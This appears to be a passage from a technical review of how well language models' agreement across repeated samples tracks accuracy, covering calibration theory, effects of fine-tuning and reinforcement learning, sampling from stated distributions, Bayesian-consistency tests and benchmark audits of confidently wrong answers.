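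Reward-based post-training can break this calibration, because the theorem depends on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose each question in a group has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model's preferred answer is right 60 percent of the time. Training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, where agreement is 1 but accuracy is still 0.6. The cross-entropy loss is instead lowest at p = 0.6. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on example answers, normally uses the cross-entropy loss and so should do less damage. The theorem doesn't prove that reward-based training must break calibration, but it gives no reason to expect calibration to survive.

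Chain-of-thought reasoning can break calibration even in a base model. The model usually can't predict its final answer to a difficult math problem until it has worked through it, which is why the reasoning is useful. The condition for calibration then fails, but the theory doesn't predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. All of the models predate the current generation. The questions came from two math sets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual sets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, on the math sets only, a chain of thought. The researchers drew 50 samples per question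 at temperature 1 and used another model, Qwen3-14B, to extract and group the answers where simple text matching wasn't enough. They then computed a smoothed version of the ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in phrases or sentences. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. This fits the theory that calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers, not on how much it knows.

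Even with 50 samples, the most frequent answer's share is on average slightly higher than its true probability. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this bias for questions where the top two answers are close. If two answers are equally likely, the formula gives an average winning share of about 0.556 with 50 samples, instead of 0.5. The bias nearly disappears when one answer is well ahead. It could explain a little of the overconfidence in these experiments, but it can't explain underconfidence.

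Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. To separate the effects of different kinds of training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the original model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two replies. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. The theory predicts this because DPO doesn't use the cross-entropy loss on example answers, although one family of 7-billion-parameter models is a small test. The abstract of the ICLR conference version attributes miscalibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas the 2025 preprint attributed it to reinforcement learning. The broader phrase includes DPO, but it also includes SFT, which should be less likely to harm calibration according to the theory.

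Base models became systematically underconfident when they wrote out a chain of thought on the two math sets. On GSM8K, the plurality answer was almost always right but often won with a modest share of the samples. The models were calibrated on the same questions when they answered directly, so neither the subject nor post-training can explain the change. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Sampling therefore doesn't always overstate confidence, and a correction that lowered every agreement score would worsen the calibration of some of these models.

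Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They attached a small trainable adapter to a base model and trained it to predict the model's final answers from the question alone, even when the original model reasoned before answering. The training targets were the model's own 50 answers to each question, right or wrong, so the test needs no answer key. They ran the test on GSM8K for five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and for all three styles of answer.

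In the 15 cases, models whose answers were easy to predict had low calibration error. The cases with poor prediction and high error were those using chain of thought, plus the smallest model answering in sentences. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, and many other things change when a model reasons. The smallest model is more informative because its answers were hard to predict and its calibration error was high even without chain of thought, but it is a single case. The probe results support the mechanism but don't rule out other explanations.

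### Evidence from 2026

Several studies from 2026 support the idea that the training objective affects calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers to the same question. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence. Qwen3 models had already gone through GRPO before their release, so SFT appears to have repaired some of the harm GRPO had done to calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the model overconfident, while SFT gave much better calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse.

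Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D. The frequencies of one-letter answers sampled at temperature 1 would converge to these probabilities, so the result also applies to sampling. Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of all six models, from an average of 0.06 to 0.19, or to 0.22 with the usual chat format. With that format, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.06 to 0.11, while that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with reward-based methods, so this comparison doesn't show which of them raised the ECE.

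Some of the harm may be over-sharpening, in which post-training pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 without changing their order much. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can undo. Developers can also change the training objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a reward that makes agreement between samples track correctness.

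*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to the second and third predictions. Earlier work on semantic calibration used short answers, whereas this study tested post-trained models, including reasoning models, on long answers to science and math questions. It used seven sets of 250 questions and ten samples per prompt. Answers to GPQA, the hardest science set, averaged about 2,400 tokens. Agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, although the theory gives no reason to expect this after reward-based training or long reasoning.

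The two studies measured slightly different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. Three of the four options are wrong, and rejecting a wrong option can be much easier than producing the right answer. One of their main summaries is the correlation between agreement and accuracy across levels of agreement. This correlation would be perfect even if a model's accuracy were always 20 points below its agreement. Their calibration plots would reveal such a gap, and they also report ECE. They left base models out of this experiment, so we can't tell from it whether post-training had made calibration worse.

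Even so, the result limits how far the predictions can guide practice. Post-trained models tended to be overconfident, and reasoning made base models underconfident, so the two errors could partly cancel when a post-trained model reasons. That would also fit the mixed results that Nakkiran and colleagues got from such models. Müller and colleagues found a related pattern in token probabilities. When they had to answer with a letter, many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whatever their accuracy. Sampling several chains of reasoning can restore some variety because different chains may reach different answers, even if each ends with near certainty, though no experiment here tests that explanation.

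The evidence for commercial models is mostly comparative. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families on three sets of open-ended questions. In most combinations of model and question set, agreement measured on separate samples had a lower calibration error than the confidence the model stated in words, though agreement could still be poorly calibrated.

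### Unfamiliar questions and hidden groups

Strictly, the theory applies only to questions drawn from the distribution on which the model trained. Models aren't trained only on GSM8K, but Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the training text is broad enough for a base model to behave as if it had trained on each of the paper's test sets. They don't extend this to every benchmark, and would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that many people answer with a common misconception. A model that predicts human text well can be confident in the same misconceptions. The theory gives even less assurance for out-of-distribution questions, where only direct tests can show whether agreement among samples still tracks accuracy.

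Calibration is also an average, and a good average can hide a group of questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Consider a geography test with 1,000 questions about capitals, where agreement is 0.8 on every question:

| Group | Questions | Agreement | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is the largest city | 800 | 0.80 | 760 | 95% |
| The capital is not the largest city | 200 | 0.80 | 40 | 20% |
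| Whole test | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 80% |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but on the 200 questions about countries like Australia, answers with 80 percent agreement are wrong 80 percent of the time. Anyone who knows which countries these are can identify the questions in advance, but the agreement scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

Base-model training should remove some errors of this kind. Changing the model's confidence to 0.95 in the large group and 0.20 in the small one would lower the average loss by about 0.24 per question, ten times the reduction in the 70 and 60 percent example. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to show that a model is calibrated on each group separately if and only if no adjustment that also takes the group into account would lower its loss. By the same reasoning as before, they expect separate calibration when the model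 can easily tell which group a question belongs to. This may explain how one base model can be calibrated on trivia and on math, since the two kinds of question look very different.

The capitals are a harder case. Recognizing that a question belongs to the second group requires knowing that the country's largest city is not its capital. A person can know this, but a model that takes Sydney for the capital of Australia doesn't. Rarity has a similar effect, because a group that makes up a tiny part of the training text adds almost nothing to the average loss, however wrong the model is about it.

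## Tests against known answer distributions

In some experiments, researchers know the correct probability of each answer. They can then compare how often the model gives each answer with the correct distribution on a single question. A calibration test has to average over many questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Researchers obtain the correct distribution by stating it in the prompt, measuring how often people or texts give each answer, or calculating it from evidence in the prompt. They estimate the model's belief from repeated answers, token probabilities, or a number the model states, but only counting repeated answers tests repeated sampling directly.

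### A distance between distributions

The total variation distance takes the gap between the two probabilities of each answer, adds up the gaps and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

Suppose a bag of balls is 50 percent red, 30 percent blue and 20 percent green, and a model simulating draws answers red 70 percent of the time, blue 20 percent and green 10 percent. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, 0.2. This means 20 of every 100 answers would have to change color to match the bag. A model that always answers red has a distance of 0.5. A model that answers red 20 percent of the time, blue 30 percent and green 50 percent has a distance of only 0.3, even though its most common answer is the least likely color. When only one answer is right, the distance is 1 minus that answer's share of the model's answers, or 0.7 in the Sydney example.

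Sampling error keeps the measured distance above zero even for a perfect sampler. With 200 samples, the distance averages about 0.04 for the three colors. For a random whole number from 1 to 100, it averages about 0.27, because each number comes up only twice on average.

### Draws from a stated distribution

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a target distribution and asked for one draw from it. They repeated each request 200 times at temperature 1 and counted the answers. With a target of 50, 30 and 20 percent, as in the bag of balls, GPT-4o gave the most likely option 98 percent of the time, a distance of about 0.48 from the target. With a target of 70 percent A and 30 percent B, it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, the answers moved to B, so the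 model was using the instruction, but only to find the more likely option.

A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. On some targets, the log-probabilities of the two leading options differed by more than 14, which makes the leader over a million times more probable than the runner-up. A 70 to 30 split corresponds to a difference of only 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, but GPT-4o's maximum is 2.

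Jang and colleagues also asked six models for a random whole number from 1 to 100, again 200 times each. In 200 fair draws, the most common number would come up about 3 percent of the time, and about 87 different numbers would appear.

| Model | Most common number | Its share | Different numbers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
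| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

The "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong as a claim about all of these models. GPT-5.4's answers were far from uniform, but also far from all being the same. On a fair coin, Gemini 3 Flash had a distance of 0.055, which a real coin often exceeds or comes close to in 200 flips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side every time, for a distance of 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash's success with the coin didn't carry over to random numbers, where it chose 42 in nine out of ten trials.

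Step-by-step instructions didn't help GPT-4o much. With one prompt, it had to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70 to 30 target, a number below 0.7 meant A. The model followed the procedure correctly, but all its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

When the researchers instead asked for the probabilities, or for a list of example draws, the average distance fell from about 0.5 to 0.03. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because the model only had to repeat the target given in the prompt. The lists also weren't independent draws. Ten separate lists of 20 had their items in nearly the same order, and the earlier failure returned when the researchers asked for a list of one. Requesting 20 samples in a single reply therefore measures something different from requesting one sample in each of 20 separate replies.

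### Where the concentration comes from

Base models did better, though not well. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on five stated target distributions. The base models' mean distance from the targets was about 0.20. Instruction tuning raised it to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 for Mistral 7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. However, the tuned Llama model came closer than its base model to a 70 to 30 target.

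The mean distance rose with each stage of training in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage. It was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 0.41 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Adding 125 percent of SFT's weight changes to the base model raised the distance to 0.41. Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly better than its base model after trillions of extra tokens of ordinary training, so additional training does not by itself increase the distance.

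We expected SFT to do less harm than reward-based training, based on the theory of semantic calibration, yet SFT produced about 40 percent of OLMo 2's total increase. This doesn't refute the theory, because SFT pushes a model toward the frequencies in its example answers, and those examples may contain very few random draws. A model can therefore match its fine-tuning data well and still simulate a coin badly. The result does show that training with the cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee that sampled shares will match a distribution the user has in mind.

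These tests have limited bearing on factual questions, where a developer wants the best answer every time. But they show that a model can be given a probability of 0.7 in its prompt, and can state it on request, without producing the corresponding answer 70 percent of the time. So an answer's frequency across repeated samples doesn't always match the probability the model would state.

### Samples that lean toward an ideal

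A model can also spread its answers widely but around the wrong center. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. One version of the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it, while another gave better grades for fewer hours. They then asked the model 100 times for the first number of hours that came to mind.

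GPT-4's sampled answers averaged 46.7 when more glubbing was better and 36.5 when less was better. When the researchers asked for the average instead, it gave figures close to the true mean in both versions. The sampled answers did not shift significantly when the prompt left out the grades or assigned them at random. The model could report what was typical, but its samples leaned toward what the prompt presented as good, much more so when less was better. The prompt did not include an instruction to draw at random from the 100 people, so the lean reflects how the model tends to respond rather than a failure to follow instructions.

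The same paper's evidence from real habits is much less convincing. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a first-to-mind number for each of 36 quantities, such as hours of television a day. The first-to-mind number fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 cases, but 32 of the 36 first-to-mind numbers were between 2 and 6. For calories consumed in a day, the model's average was 2,400, its ideal was 2,000 and its first-to-mind number was 3.7. That counts as a shift toward the ideal, though it looks more like a default small number. The ideal was below the average for most of the quantities, so defaulting to small numbers would produce the reported pattern without any pull toward the ideal.

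Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, extended the claim to areas such as public health and economic trends. Their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that samples lean toward the ideal across 500 concepts and 15 models, more strongly in larger and instruction-tuned models. In a medical example, GPT-4, acting as a doctor, tended to recommend recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average. The invented hobby is still the cleanest test, because the researchers set both the typical value and the ideal.

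### Questions with measured answer frequencies

Many ordinary questions have several acceptable answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues concluded that methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty fail on such ambiguous questions. To test the methods, they built two question sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, which give a probability for each valid answer. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes the method for MAQA*, which counts how often each valid answer appears alongside the question's keywords in large collections of text, including Wikipedia, and turns the counts into shares. If three valid answers appear 500, 300 and 200 times, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

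The main advantage of the target probabilities is that they don't depend on any model's output. But they measure how often texts mention each answer, and all the listed answers are valid. A model that always gives the most-mentioned answer is never wrong, yet its distance from the target is 0.5. So a large distance on such a question means the model's answers don't match how often texts mention them, but the answers may still all be correct.

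Ambiguity causes trouble for any confidence score based on samples alone. Suppose a model splits its answers 60 to 40 on two questions. The first has two valid answers with exactly those frequencies, so the distance from the known distribution is 0. The second has a single right answer, which the model gives 60% of the time, so the distance is 0.4. Agreement is 0.6 on both questions, and every other statistic of the answer shares is also identical. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the samples, such as whether the question allows several answers.

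*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the original set of multi-answer questions, found the effect in practice. Confidence measures were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (they had a lower AUROC) on questions with several answers than on questions with one. The drop was much larger on MAQA's world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, an older set of ambiguous questions. *MAQA* attributes this difference to wording, because most AmbigQA questions are phrased as though they have a single answer. Ambiguity that only an annotator notices may not make a model's answers much more varied.

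Frequencies from opinion polls have a clearer meaning because they count real people. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party followed Pew's sample. The pooled answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from the poll results. Giving the model the profiles of people who had actually answered each question didn't help, as the distance was then 0.48.

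That test varied the person described in the prompt. The researchers also tested repeated sampling by sending GPT-4o 100 combinations of person and question, 50 times each at temperature 1. For 57 of them, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. Real people who share six demographic traits still disagree with one another, so these unanimous answers are very weak evidence of how such a group would respond.

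When asked for the whole distribution of public opinion in one reply, GPT-4o gave numbers that were an average distance of 0.22 from the poll results. Unlike in the coin tests, the prompt didn't contain the answer, though the model may be partly recalling results that Pew has published. The stated numbers were clearly more accurate than the counted answers, even on the 25 questions where the stated numbers were worst. On those questions, the distance was 0.34 for the stated numbers and 0.49 for the counted answers.

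Randomizing the order of options, phrasing and prompt layout for each request recovered some of the missing variety and reduced the mean distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation or raising the temperature to 1.5 had almost no effect. Almost any extra variety will bring unanimous answers closer to those of a divided public, so the improvement alone is weak evidence. But with two small Qwen models, the new answers were closer to the distribution that the model itself described than to an even spread over the options. For these questions, a single fixed prompt had hidden part of what the model could express.

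### The martingale test

Researchers can also put evidence in the prompt and check whether the model's beliefs change as a Bayesian's would. One test doesn't require knowing the correct posterior. It relies on the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian's expected future prediction equals the present one.

In the earlier example of a coin that has landed heads twice, the Bayesian gives the next toss a 0.75 chance of heads. Her prediction for the toss after that rises to 0.80 if she imagines the next one landing heads and falls to 0.60 if she imagines tails. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, her average prediction is still 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75. Imagined tosses contain no new evidence, so they can't change her belief on average. If a model also started at 0.75 but predicted 0.90 after an imagined head and 0.60 after an imagined tail, its average prediction would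 rise to 0.825 because of data it generated itself.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model observations from a simple known source, let it generate more one after another, and checked whether its predictions shifted on average. The predictions stayed stable on average over short generated sequences but drifted over longer ones. They called this drift "introspective hallucination" and concluded that the models' learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. This is a problem for the implicit-Bayes argument, but the models are old, and drift over a long sequence matters less for a single answer to one question.

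Unlike ordinary repeated sampling, this test puts each generated answer back into the prompt before the model produces the next. Someone who knows that a coin is biased 75 percent toward heads makes the same next prediction as someone who has only seen two heads, and thousands of independent samples would look the same for both. After an imagined tail, however, the first person still gives heads a probability of 0.75, while the second lowers it to 0.60. Falck and colleagues make the formal point that sequences of answers, unlike single-step predictions, can reveal how much of the uncertainty comes from lack of data.

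A model that ignored all evidence and always predicted 0.5 would pass the test perfectly, so passing doesn't show that a belief is correct. Failing is more informative, provided the order of the observations doesn't matter. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) drops that condition and applies the property to a model's successive answers to one question. If the answer probabilities settle without drifting, the range of values they might settle on serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

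*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning. It compares a model's belief before and after it reasons, and fits a line that predicts the change from the starting belief. For a Bayesian, the slope is zero. If beliefs of 0.7 typically rose to 0.8 and beliefs of 0.3 fell to 0.2, the slope would be 0.5, a sign that reasoning was entrenching the initial view. In such a model, longer reasoning could make samples agree more without any new evidence.

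### Comparison with a calculated posterior

If a prompt specifies the starting probabilities and how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior to compare with the model's answers. Early results were mixed. AutoElicit (2024) found that a model matched the Bayesian calculation on one medical dataset but not on another.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses an artificial task in which a model must identify an invented protein. The prompt lists eight classes, their starting probabilities, the results of up to six experiments and the chances of each result. The paper takes the model's belief from stated probabilities or token probabilities, not from repeated answers. It measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and large when the model nearly rules out something still plausible.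 If the true posterior is 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.78 for an estimate of 0.99 and 0.01, but only 0.08 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.5.

Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged widely from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The newer ones, such as Gemma 4 31B, often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior. On a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes reported invented results. When it could run Python code, its error fell to nearly zero.

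These are good results for stated beliefs, but they don't carry over to beliefs measured by counting sampled answers. A model that calculates a posterior of 0.7 for one protein and then names the most likely protein will name that one in every sample, not in 70% of them.

A second test by Filbry and colleagues is closer to repeated sampling because it used separate conversations. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for two outcomes that can't both happen. When each question had its own conversation, contradictions appeared in more than half the cases for almost every model and type of contradiction. When all the questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Some of the contradictions may be ordinary variation between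 replies, but they are so frequent that it's hard to treat answers from separate conversations as readings of one stable set of beliefs.

Training can bring a model's choices closer to the Bayesian ones. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model recommends one of three flights and learns the user's preferences over five rounds. They compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a program that calculates the Bayesian recommendation. The version without extra training matched the program about a third of the time, which is chance. The version trained on the user's true choices matched it 69 percent of the time, and the version trained on the program's recommendations matched it 84 percent of the time.

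Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the model's preferences by the token probabilities of the flight numbers 1, 2 and 3. With repeated sampling at temperature 1, each flight's share of the answers would approach its probability. Both trained versions put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian program did in its standard setting. That may be fine for recommending flights, but someone who counted the recommendations would mistake a slight preference for a strong one.

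## Benchmark audits of agreement and error

Most benchmarks have an answer key but no known distribution of answers. To audit agreement on such a benchmark, a researcher samples a model many times on each question and checks how often the most common answer is right at each level of agreement. Audits summarize the results with different measures, and the same samples can look fine on one and alarming on another.

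### Five questions as an example

Suppose a model answers each of five four-option questions ten times:

| Question | Samples with the right answer | Samples with the plurality answer | Plurality answer | Change from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | right | +50 points |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | wrong | −10 points |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | wrong | −10 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | wrong | −10 points |

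Agreement, the third column divided by ten, averages 0.74. The vote is right on two questions out of five, or 40 percent.

The plurality answer is wrong on two of the three questions with agreement of at least 0.8. This 67 percent error rate is slightly higher than the 60 percent on the whole set.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), we can put the same three questions in one group and the other two in a second group. The first group has an average agreement of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.57. The second has an agreement of 0.5 and one right answer out of two, so its gap is zero. The first group contains 60 percent of the questions, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.57, or 0.34.

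The last column compares a vote over all ten samples with one sample picked at random. On question 2, a single sample is right half the time and the vote is right, a gain of 50 points. On questions 3 to 5, a single sample is right a tenth of the time and the vote is wrong. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on three of the five questions but raises the average from 36 to 40 percent.

### Wrong answers at high agreement

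Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) measures how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, are wrong when a model's repeated answers to a question largely agree. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the 265,000 samples. Each wrote their own prompts and asked every assigned question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, and AIME, a math competition.

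On GPQA, the results were:

| Model | Mean agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Error rate among those | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other the most, but the model was no more accurate than mini. When at least 80 percent of its samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 40 to 56 percent). Its error rate on the remaining questions, calculated from the table, was about 65 percent. High agreement was therefore a fairly weak sign that an answer was correct. It was a much stronger sign for mini with chain-of-thought prompts, where the error rates were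 28 percent at high agreement and about 62 percent otherwise.

The chain-of-thought figures come from a separate comparison in which the same participants ran mini with and without reasoning on the same questions. Reasoning lowered mini's ECE from 0.30 to 0.22 and its error rate at high agreement from 39 to 28 percent. This fits the earlier finding that post-trained models can be better calibrated when they reason than when they answer with a single letter.

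Ding also computed Spearman's rank correlation between agreement and whether the plurality answer was right. This measures how strongly higher agreement goes with being right, with zero meaning no relation. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary far more than on GPQA's four-option questions.

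The best of these correlations are stronger than Ding's description of them as weak suggests. Because an answer is either right or wrong, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of at most about 0.87. The highest, 0.59 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, corresponds to an AUROC of up to 0.87, which is a good ranking. The lowest, 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62, not far above chance.

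Several participants ran each question, which also made it possible to check whether confident errors recurred. Ding called a result confidently wrong if agreement was at least 0.8 and at most 30 percent of the samples were right. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28 percent of the GPQA questions in every run and on 50 percent in at least one. The prompts varied, so one unlucky batch can't explain the 28 percent. But each question had only 2.5 runs per condition on average, so "every run" often means two or three, and classmates may have shared code. Some questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, and shuffling the options suggested that part of the agreement came from their positions.

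Nobody recorded which model versions the participants used, or when. To check the main comparison, Ding reran 48 GPQA questions with the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, using one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (0.89 against 0.82), but each model answered 48 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1's ECE was again higher and its rank correlation lower, though these differences were small enough to be noise. The rerun confirms that GPT-4.1's higher agreement did not come with higher accuracy, but it is too small to confirm that agreement ranks GPT-4.1's answers less well than mini's.

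### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the errors that repeated sampling can't reveal. When a model's greedy answer (its answer at temperature zero) was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Two answers counted as having the same meaning if an entailment model classified each as implying the other.

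This definition is strict. If a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.95, all 15 samples will match it only 46 percent of the time. At 0.99, the figure is 86 percent. The count also depends on temperature, since lowering it usually makes unanimous answers more common.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

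Unanimous answers can become more reliable as models grow, even when self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 self-consistent errors, and gives 400 unanimous right answers. For a larger model, the counts are 100, 60 and 740. Self-consistent errors rise from 17 to 38 percent of all errors, so someone who looks for disagreement to catch errors will miss a larger share of them. But the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust one answer, falls from 13 to 7.5 percent.

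The paper's other main result concerns detectors, methods for flagging wrong answers. Semantic entropy, a widely used detector, groups a model's samples by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. It is zero when every sample means the same thing, and a high value suggests an error. Tan and colleagues tested it with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built two sets of answers from each benchmark, with the same number of wrong answers in each. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other, and the remaining answers in both sets were right.

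Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, with an average of 0.46, which is no better than chance.

A collapse like this was unavoidable because the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors for showing no disagreement, so their entropy should be zero, the lowest possible value. A right answer can at best tie with them. If 90 percent of the right answers are also unanimous, a random right answer ties with a random wrong one 90 percent of the time and looks less certain the other 10 percent. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.45. In general, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that are unanimous, so it can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight measured values, 0.52 and 0.54, were slightly above this limit, which could happen if the detector's ten samples were not among the 15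 used for selection.

The result therefore shows what kind of error semantic entropy misses, not how often it fails on ordinary questions. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the researchers did not use those detectors to select the errors. One method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true" as the score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, and tested on questions from the same benchmark they were trained on, scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on inconsistent errors and between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The activations therefore contained some information about self-consistent errors, and adding a classifier that uses a second model's activations helped detect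 more of them.

### Questions that voting makes worse

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. The August 2026 audit tested two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, with 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7. It counted a question as harmed if a vote over all 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample, by any amount.

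Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama. Bahuguna had used 47 of the questions to predict that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions, and fixed this prediction before testing it on the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3 percent of those 151 for Qwen and 65.6 percent for Llama.

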